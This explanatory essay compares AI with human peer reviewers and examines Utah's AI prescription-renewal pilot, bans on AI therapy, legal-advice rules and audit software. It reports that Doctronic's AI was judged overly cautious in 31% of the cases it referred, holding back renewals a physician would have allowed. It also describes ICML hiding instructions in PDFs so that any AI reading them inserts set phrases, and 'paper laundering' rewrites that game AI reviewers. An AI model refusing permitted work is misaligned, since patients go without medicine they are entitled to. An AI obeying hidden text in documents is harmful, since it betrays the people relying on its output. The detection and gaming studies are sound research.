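King and Worthington took their human reviews from Harvard's *rapidPeer*, a service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they send it to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well, asks them to read the whole paper and offers good ones the prospect of more work. In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated their review's quality as high or very high, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). These reviews are a much stronger comparator than those of the average journal referee. According to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, had suggested comparing AI with the median reviewer, who is tired and unpaid.

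Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed all 124 manuscripts in the collection, which had 134 human reviews because ten papers had two. In one version of the test, Claude had only the manuscript and the instructions the human reviewers received. In the other, it had a prompt written for AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

A model from a different company, GPT-5.5, then compared each AI review with the human one. The order of two texts can affect an AI judge's verdict, so GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was chosen both times. The AI reviews with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs and the human reviews won none. In the other two pairs, the verdict changed with the order.

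Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that an AI had written any of them. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). If those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 95%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance, although three editors are a small sample.

AI models sometimes favor text that other AI models wrote, and GPT-5.5 could favor even a rival company's model. To check for this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. They also compared only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage both times.

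Comparisons of AI and human reviews need to account for length because readers tend to rate longer reviews more highly. In an experiment at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human referees than a single human reviewer did, but this advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for length.

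King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, using the AI reviews written without web search. According to EconoTimes, the manuscripts contradicted 152 of 956 human claims (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 AI claims (5.5%), or about 1.1 errors per human review and 0.4 per AI review. The AI cited no invented sources. Claims that nobody could verify stayed in the totals but did not count as errors, so a reviewer who made many vague claims would look more accurate than they were. Even so, the difference is large, and it is evidence against the common worry that AI reviewers make things up.

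They did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, or what would happen to a field that relied on AI reviewing. They also did not test publication decisions. The human reviews were not written to guide those decisions, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal.

### Objections to the comparison

This one-sided result made some readers suspicious. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) remarks that effects in research are hardly ever so clear. But a win rate measures how often one review is better, not by how much. The AI would win every pair even if GPT-5.5 rated each AI review only very slightly more thorough than its human counterpart.

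Erz also collects objections from researchers who had read the paper's appendix. They noted that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, so the result is weak evidence about qualitative work. They also objected that an AI had produced the criteria for comparing the reviews, with no check against criteria devised by people. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes the seven areas of comparison as rapidPeer's own, which would weaken the second objection, though an AI did choose which areas applied to each manuscript.

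Another objection is that the editors were apparently not specialists in the papers' subjects. This one is harder to answer because they saw only the reviews, not the manuscripts, so they could tell which review was more specific and constructive but not whether its criticisms were right. King and Worthington's other checks deal with part of the problem. Dolan reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full manuscript. But GPT-5.5 may share some of Claude's blind spots, in which case it would undervalue a criticism that only the human reviewer had made. The remedy would be to have specialists read the papers and judge the reviews.

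A project at Carnegie Mellon University came closer to this by having scientists judge AI and human reviews one criticism at a time. On whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is far below King and Worthington's figure, but the best of several referees is a high bar. If a paper had three referees and the AI were as good as each of them, it would come first only about a quarter of the time. The result therefore also favours the AI, by a more believable margin.

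Erz accepts that AI is excellent at reviewing and uses it on his own drafts, but he objects to the implication that people should therefore stop reviewing.

### Results from journals and conferences

Comparisons at individual journals have favoured human reviewers in some cases and AI in others. King and Worthington summarise one at *BMJ Open*, where human referees raised more detailed and varied points about 119 articles than ChatGPT did. In another comparison, covering 40 submissions to a cardiology journal, a pair of editors scored reviews without knowing who or what had written them, and put those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini ahead of the human ones on five of seven criteria. The models, referees and ways of judging differed, so the two results don't show that AI is better at reviewing cardiology papers than general medical ones.

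The largest trial took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, where every paper in full review also received an AI report. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in stages, for example checking its mathematics by running code, and then criticised and revised its own draft review. The system finished every review in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

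Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews, rating them on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The AI's biggest lead, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and include unhelpful suggestions. Respondents had chosen to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI, so their attitudes to AI may have affected the ratings in either direction.

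The complaint about technical errors seems to contradict King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims. AAAI ran its reviews in 2025, on an older model, which probably explains part of the discrepancy. Readers may also notice an AI's mistakes more than a colleague's.

Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These answers support using AI and human reviewers together. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and the survey cannot show whether those changes were improvements.

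An AI can also help a referee without writing the review. In an experiment covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose which reviews would receive automated feedback. Reviewers could ignore feedback they thought was wrong. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

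There is less evidence that AI filters papers well. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find some of the flaws. The AAAI system also caught more planted weaknesses than a simple AI review did. Both results suggest that AI can find errors that people miss, but the papers' authors were not trying to get an error past an AI.

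### Diversity and gaming

Baumann and colleagues set two conditions an AI reviewer must meet before anyone automates reviewing. It must preserve the diversity of views that several referees provide, and authors must not be able to raise its scores easily without improving the science. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, because a community would still have to decide who is accountable and how much human oversight to give up.

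To test the first condition, Baumann and colleagues took all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Detection software had classified 15,899 of these reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the reviews were on a scale where 1 means identical. AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The difference is small, and some of the other reviews may have had AI help.

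The difference was bigger in a simulation where AI reviewers wrote several reviews of each of 60 papers. The average similarity between AI reviews of the same paper was 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. The AI reviewers also repeated questions that would suit almost any paper. The phrase "if not, can you comment on" appeared in GPT reviews of 13.3% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

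Three good referees who all notice the same fatal error will write similar reports, and that similarity would count as a fault under Baumann and colleagues' measure. But the recycled questions suggest that much of the similarity between AI reviews has nothing to do with the paper under review. King and Worthington compared one AI review with one human review, so their comparison does not show how much a second review of either kind adds. Journals usually get two or three reviews, and a second AI review may add much less than a second human one.

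Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI scores predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper. Across 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and the AI scores 0.710. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

This looks like clear evidence that human scores are better, but it has several weaknesses:

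- The committee saw the human scores when it made its decisions, so they partly predict themselves. It saw the AI-generated ones too, but may have given them less weight.
- Since only about a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, most of these papers probably had more human scores than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy.
- Reviewers who secretly handed their work to a chatbot may have used a poor prompt, and careless reviewers were presumably more likely to do it.

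AUC here is also a form of concordance, so an AI that judged papers better than the committee did could have a lower one.

The test of whether AI reviewers can be gamed is more convincing. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI the full text of a paper and an AI-written review, and told it to rewrite the paper. They call this *paper laundering*. It involved no new experiments and cost about $0.25 per paper. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on 60 papers, and scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewriting added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Most of the larger changes were new interpretations that the results did not support, so some papers probably got worse as their scores rose.

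Suppose a conference accepted the quarter of papers with the highest AI scores, and the scores had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If one average author gained 0.45 points and nobody else did, that author's chance of acceptance would rise from 25% to about 41%. If every author gained 0.45 points, the cut-off would rise by the same amount and nobody's chance would improve. An author who refused to take part would then have only about a 13% chance, so even authors who disliked the practice would have a strong reason to join in.

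Clearer papers deserve better scores, and Wang and colleagues caution that a higher score for the same scientific content does not by itself show manipulation. The unsupported interpretations make it difficult to defend the rewriting as clearer presentation here. A better objection is that all three reviewers were AI models, so the experiment gives no comparable figure for humans. Human referees may also give higher marks to confident, well-organised prose. If the same rewriting raised their scores by 0.4 points, the AI reviewers would be hardly more vulnerable than humans.

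Baumann and colleagues don't state how much similarity would be too much, or how small a gain from rewriting would be acceptable. Without such limits, an AI's backers couldn't know whether they had met the two conditions. A journal could set the limits by first measuring both among its own referees.

### Why hold AI to a higher standard?

Baumann and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI should not be held to a higher standard than human reviewers, because human review is also biased, inconsistent and open to manipulation. For example, groups of researchers have colluded to approve each other's papers.

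One argument against relying on AI reviewers is that models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Human referees have different prejudices, which partly cancel out when a committee combines their views. In one simulation, the scores of different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviewers may also be easier to game, because the same kind of rewriting raised scores from several models, while an author who learns how to please one human referee has learned little about the next.

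A sufficiently accurate AI could miss fewer flaws than a panel of three human referees, even if every copy of the AI missed the same ones. Shared errors alone therefore do not show that a human panel would catch more flaws.

They also argue that nobody can call AI less biased than people, because there is no agreed truth about how good a paper is. By the same reasoning, nobody can show that referees recognise quality better than an AI does, so the outcome depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. The argument also doesn't cover everything referees do, since we can check whether a review caught a planted error, and a paper retracted for fabricated data was a bad one to accept.

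Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, puts the burden on AI more simply. In *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, he would hold off on AI peer review until it has passed a review of its own. Human peer review has never passed such a test, as Rennie's remark about drugs implied, so Jacobson's rule needs a further reason for treating the two differently, which the concentration of errors could supply.

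### Rules and what reviewers do

Conferences and journals have already set rules while this argument continues, and their rules conflict. NeurIPS prohibited AI for the main reviewing tasks in 2025, while ICLR allowed reviewers to write with it in 2026. Medical journals ban it more often than AI conferences do, mainly to protect unpublished manuscripts. In finance, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable, but Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026).

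ICML tried two rules at once in 2026. One banned reviewers from using AI. The other let them use it to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or to suggest points for the review. For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. The organisers randomly selected a tenth of the remaining papers (1,686) and moved them to reviewers who had to follow the ban.

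Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule had little effect on outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer. In a separate comparison of reviewers on the same 940 papers, average scores under the two rules were nearly identical. The similar acceptance rates suggest that AI help did not make reviewers more lenient, but they cannot show that the same papers would have been accepted under both rules.

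Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted a use it did not allow. Many blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. The true figures could be higher, because the survey excluded people the conference had already caught. Detection software classified only about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as human-written, though such software often mistakes polished human writing for AI text.

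Because of those mistakes, ICML used a stricter method to decide whom to punish. It hid instructions in each PDF telling any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output, and a person checked every match. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among about 53,000 reviews. They caught 398 reviewers who had their own papers at the conference, and rejected 497 of those papers. The conference needed very strong proof before it accused anyone, which is close to the opposite of MiDAS. The drawback was that most violations went unpunished, because the method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

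Secret, rule-breaking use of chatbots by committee members affects the burden of proof for official AI reviewers. A committee that rejects an official AI reviewer may still get reviews from these chatbots, which nobody has tested and no editor can take into account. Wrongly rejecting an official AI reviewer therefore does more harm than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes a simple choice between human and AI review, and part of the human review the committee is trying to protect has already been lost.

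### Commenting and deciding

A bad comment usually wastes no more than an afternoon of an author's time, but a real error that no one points out may be published. If H is 10 and L is 30 for AI comments sent to authors alongside human reviews, the threshold is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. King and Worthington's results and the AAAI survey comfortably exceed that. They also give reasonable support for replacing human comments with AI ones where the wait for a referee is long.

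Decisions about publication are different because a bad AI could reject a whole school of thought at every journal that used it, and authors would start writing for the AI as soon as they knew it was deciding. If H is 90 and L is still 30, the threshold is 0.75, which the existing evidence does not meet. King and Worthington did not study decisions, and Baumann and colleagues showed that low-effort rewriting changes the scores that an automatic decision would depend on. Newer models may be less affected by such rewriting, but someone would have to test them.

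Turner, who had earlier argued that AI should only support human reviewers, makes a similar distinction. He thinks his position may be too cautious about comments, given King and Worthington's results. But he holds that deciding whether a sound paper belongs in a particular journal means judging what a field should read, and that a person must make that judgement and answer for it.

King and Worthington's suggestions for journals keep an editor in charge. In one, a journal would publish an official AI prompt. Authors would run it on their papers, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would read these alongside a second AI review, generated from a secret prompt, and call in human referees only for hard cases.

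The plan would give authors fast comments and let them correct errors before anyone else saw the paper. It would also encourage them to revise until the official AI gave a favourable review, which is very close to what Baumann and colleagues did. The secret prompt offers some protection, but perhaps not much, since rewriting raised the scores given by models from different developers. An editor who read only the two AI reviews and the author's letter would mostly be approving the AI's judgement.

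Two conferences set up further experiments in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can use freely, or with an AI that gives them more structured guidance. The senior members who rate the reviews don't know which group each review came from. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, shows AI reviews only to a paper's authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI's points were. Neither conference appears to have reported results by early December 2026.

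The EMNLP design avoids most of the risks because a bad AI review cannot get a paper rejected. It should also produce better evidence about comments than King and Worthington's editors could, since authors know their own papers, although they may overrate reviews that praise them. But neither experiment lets an AI accept or reject a paper, so neither can show how authors would behave if one did.

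## AI in place of licensed professionals

The NeurIPS and EMNLP experiments leave the decision about each paper to people. A pilot in Utah is meant to let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed Utah to waive that law for its product. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange a temporary waiver if the agency that regulates the occupation agrees.

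### How the pilot works

A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of a medicine she already takes. The software checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but not for controlled substances.

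The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards.
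3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

AI assists the professional in the first phase and replaces them in the other two. A review in the second phase could still catch a mistake, but perhaps after the patient has taken the first pills.

The state has since lengthened phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office has given its approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

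The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the score it has to reach. Doctronic therefore bears the burden of proof, with no stated standard for meeting it. Utah has been stricter with its newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI assesses a condition and starts treatment. Before these pilots can move beyond having every case reviewed in advance, physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

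### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published early results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

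Under the 95% rule, Doctronic would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second, 97%. The first is the better measure because a renewal counts towards the 97% if either doctor approves it, so a second opinion can only raise the score. If two doctors each objected to 9% of renewals for unrelated reasons, at least one of them would approve 99.2% (1 − 0.09²), even if all their objections were sound. A fairer check would also have sent the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

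The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered it overly cautious in 31% of them. The AI and physicians therefore agreed in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). In 8.7% of all cases the AI held back a renewal that a physician thought it could have made, and in 6.5% it recommended one that a physician questioned. The state welcomed the caution. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients an unnecessary referral, but it would probably also let through more doubtful renewals, and the published results would no longer describe the system in use.

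The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a more sensible standard than perfect agreement, which doctors do not achieve either. But the AI's disagreements could be more serious even if they are no more frequent. Two doctors might differ over whether to order a routine blood test, while the AI might differ from both by overlooking a dangerous drug interaction.

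Doctronic used a published scale to rate how serious the disagreements were, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk," according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has started an independent evaluation.

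The status page also mentions that outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office replied that the safeguards protect typical users. A patient who wants a drug a doctor would refuse is not a typical user, though the ban on controlled substances removes the most obvious reasons to cheat.

### What a clean record would prove

Suppose none of the first 250 renewals harms anyone. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/250, or 1 in 83. After 1,250 renewals without harm, it could still be as high as 1 in 417. If the AI then renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would mean about 240 harmed patients a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often doctors' own renewals cause the same harm, which the agreement does not require anyone to measure.

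Even these figures make the AI look safer than it is, because a doctor had to approve every renewal in phase one. To learn how safe the AI is on its own, the state has to count the dangerous renewals that doctors stopped as well as the harm that reached patients.

Counting renewals by group of medicines is an improvement. Suppose that only eight of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, and all eight had gone well. The rate of harm for blood thinners could still have been as high as 31%, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. If 250 renewals in that group alone had all gone well, the limit would fall to 1 in 83. But groups with few patients may take years to reach 250 renewals.

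Phase three depends on sampling. If the AI handled 10,000 renewals a month and 1 in 1,000 was dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten dangerous ones. A 10% sample would have about a 35% chance. After three months of 5% samples, there would still be about a 20% chance that reviewers had seen none of the 30.

Another company, Nolla Health, got permission in autumn 2026 to let its AI write first prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the opening stage covers only 100 patients. Even if none of them is harmed, the true harm rate could be as high as 3%. That risk is much easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

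### The medical board, the state and the physicians

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said that he and his colleagues learned of the AI prescription-renewal pilot from the news when it began in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state had signed the agreement about three months earlier. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard only afterwards and asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions.

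The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce officials argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and suggested that writing such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the open-meetings law.

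This reply deals with phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what comes later. The two sides disagree less about phase two than they appear to. In its letter, the state accepts that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before doctors stop checking renewals in advance, which puts the burden of persuasion on the company. The board wanted the pilot to stop until there was evidence, while the state wanted to produce that evidence by continuing the pilot.

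For phase one, the state has the better argument. Suspension would have ended the data collection and protected few patients, as long as the reviewing doctors read each case. They may not always do so. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned in June of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

The College urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" clear, independently validated evidence showed they were safe, effective and equitable. It argued that concordance alone does not establish safety. A proper evaluation would also have to check whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. The College treated the renewals that physicians had questioned as a reason for caution, although second reviewers sided with the AI in most of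 those cases.

The College's demand for independent evidence is reasonable, since the figures so far come from the company's own doctors. But the College did not specify how much evidence would be enough, or whether the AI should be compared with a careful physician or a hurried one. Without a set standard, an opponent can always ask for another study. Physicians also stand to lose work, but Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no such interest, agreed that renewals often need individual judgement and are not a low-risk task to automate.

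The dispute changed the process. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals, and third parties will run clinical and technical checks on applicants. In October, the state promoted its outside evaluators alongside the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### Who answers for a mistake

Every AI prescription renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and Utah says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But under the state's agreement with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The state has also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract,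 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

An injured patient can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. Companies in the programme must now carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. The patient would still have to prove her case, but the software must log every decision, which should give her better evidence than the subpostmasters had from Horizon.

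### The argument from access

The best argument for going ahead is that some people have no doctor to ask. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Without the AI, a patient whose blood pressure prescription runs out two months before the next appointment may have to go without medicine.

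The office also disputed what critics were comparing Doctronic with. Some critics wanted it to consult each patient's full medical record. But Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, from the dispensing record alone and without the prescriber's permission. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for strangers, and busy clinics approve them in batches. A strict records requirement would hold the AI to a standard that several of these services do not meet, and would exclude many of the patients the pilot is supposed to help. The office preferred that Doctronic recommend a records search or a free video visit and note why patients declined.

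The office acknowledged the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist often knows the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. An incomplete record also matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mostly covers. The office replied that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum asked for blood test results before Doctronic renews three blood thinners, and for a recent test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, so the list evidently still included some such medicines. The state later removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital.

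Nobody has yet shown how large the benefit is. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicine, and about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That would be at most 37,500 deaths, and his examples of friction include patients who cannot afford the drug, whom a quicker renewal would not help. The office acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The backers are relying on a large L in the threshold formula, H/(H + L), where L is the harm of refusing a good AI, but they have not been asked to prove that L is large.

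### The federal regulator

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

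Utah could not waive federal law, and its agreement leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal approval it needs. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the same unsettled questions, including whether the product is a medical device and whether only a human may prescribe. As long as the FDA does not intervene, a company can proceed without proving anything to the agency. The 1938 drug law also allowed products onto the market if the agency did not act, but the manufacturer had to submit an application first.

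### Licences for AI systems

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI to meet rigorous common standards, as doctors do. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah's officials listed licensing as one of four possible long-term models. Under the licensing model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules.

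Licensing would clearly place the burden of proof on the developer at the start. Once a doctor is licensed, the burden usually shifts to the board, which has to show cause to revoke the licence. This works tolerably well for people because they change slowly, but a licensed AI could change overnight. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a product after adoption without facing the original degree of scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs to its list. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version and set of tasks, and the developer would have to prove its case again whenever either changed substantially.

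An examination is also weaker evidence about an AI than about a person. A medical student who passes has spent years with patients under supervision, and examiners know roughly how people with such knowledge behave. An AI can pass the same examination and still make mistakes that no student would make, so the residency is probably the more informative half of Utah's proposal. Revoking an AI's licence would also be harder than revoking a person's, since every patient would lose the service at once.

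The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if a state law authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The developer would have to persuade both the state and the FDA, and no evidence could make up for the lack of a state law. The bill itself sets no test of prescribing skill. FDA clearance generally requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so later AI prescribers might have to match only an earlier one, and small shortfalls could accumulate.

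### Bans on AI therapy

An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year that forbids companies from presenting an AI as capable of providing mental health care.

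Neither law gives a developer a way to prove its case. In practice the threshold is 1, and only the legislature can lower it. This could be justified if a bad AI therapist might drive someone to suicide and no feasible trial were large enough to rule that out. But a ban also takes no account of the care people would otherwise get. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025) found that symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. The trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations, but the result is still relevant to someone whose only other option is the waiting list. Banning products sold as therapy may also leave that person confiding in a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose.

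Utah instead regulated mental health chatbots with a 2025 law that requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they may do with personal information. A company accused of practising without a licence has a defence if it can show that it followed a safety policy filed with the state. The policy must include testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. The company thus bears the burden of proof, and its chatbot is compared with a human professional.

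### Legal advice

American states also restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. A regulator who accuses a software company of breaking this rule has to prove that the company practised law through its software, but doesn't have to prove that the advice was bad. The company can't defend itself by showing that the advice was accurate. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled against the seller of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. As well as filling in forms, the software chose which legal exemptions a customer should claim.

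In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned a program called *Quicken Family Lawyer* as unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature responded within months by exempting software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, without requiring sellers to provide evidence of its quality.

Consumer law comes closest to requiring evidence that the product works. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and may no longer claim that its service performs like a lawyer without evidence. But this burden applies only to advertised claims. A company that promised less could sell the same software without testing it, and a tenant facing eviction would still not know whether to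 rely on it.

Utah's Supreme Court has run a separate programme since 2020, in which approved companies can offer legal services that would otherwise be unlawful. According to the *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, some of these companies use a compliance attorney who is subject to professional discipline, but the programme has never required one. The companies must report on harm that their customers suffer, much as Doctronic does. Complaints are weaker evidence here, because a tenant who loses her home after bad advice may never learn that she had a good defence.

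## AI in audits and certification

An AI could be more accurate than any auditor and still be unable to replace one, because an investor relies on the word of an outsider who could have refused to give it. An audit opinion that a company wrote about itself is nearly worthless to an investor, even if every word is true, because a dishonest company would have written the same thing. Legal advice is different, since sound advice helps a tenant no matter who wrote it.

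Suppose that 10% of companies have seriously misstated accounts, and that audit software passes all of the sound accounts and 20% of the misstated ones. Of every 1,000 companies, 920 pass, and about 2.2% of those (20 companies) have misstated accounts. Now suppose each company runs the software itself, adjusts the settings and publishes the result only when it passes. If every company with misstated accounts eventually finds settings that work, all 1,000 pass, and 10% of those have misstated accounts. Investors then learn nothing from a pass, even though the software itself is no worse.

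### A million invoices and one setting

A hypothetical wholesaler issues a million invoices a year. To meet its profit target, it records 3,000 January sales in December, about ten days before it delivers the goods. Its finance director has bought an AI that compares every invoice with the delivery record and flags any delivery that came too long after the invoice. With a limit of five days, the AI would flag all 3,000. The finance director sets the limit at 15 days, explaining that winter deliveries often run late. The AI then accurately reports that it tested a million invoices and found no exceptions.

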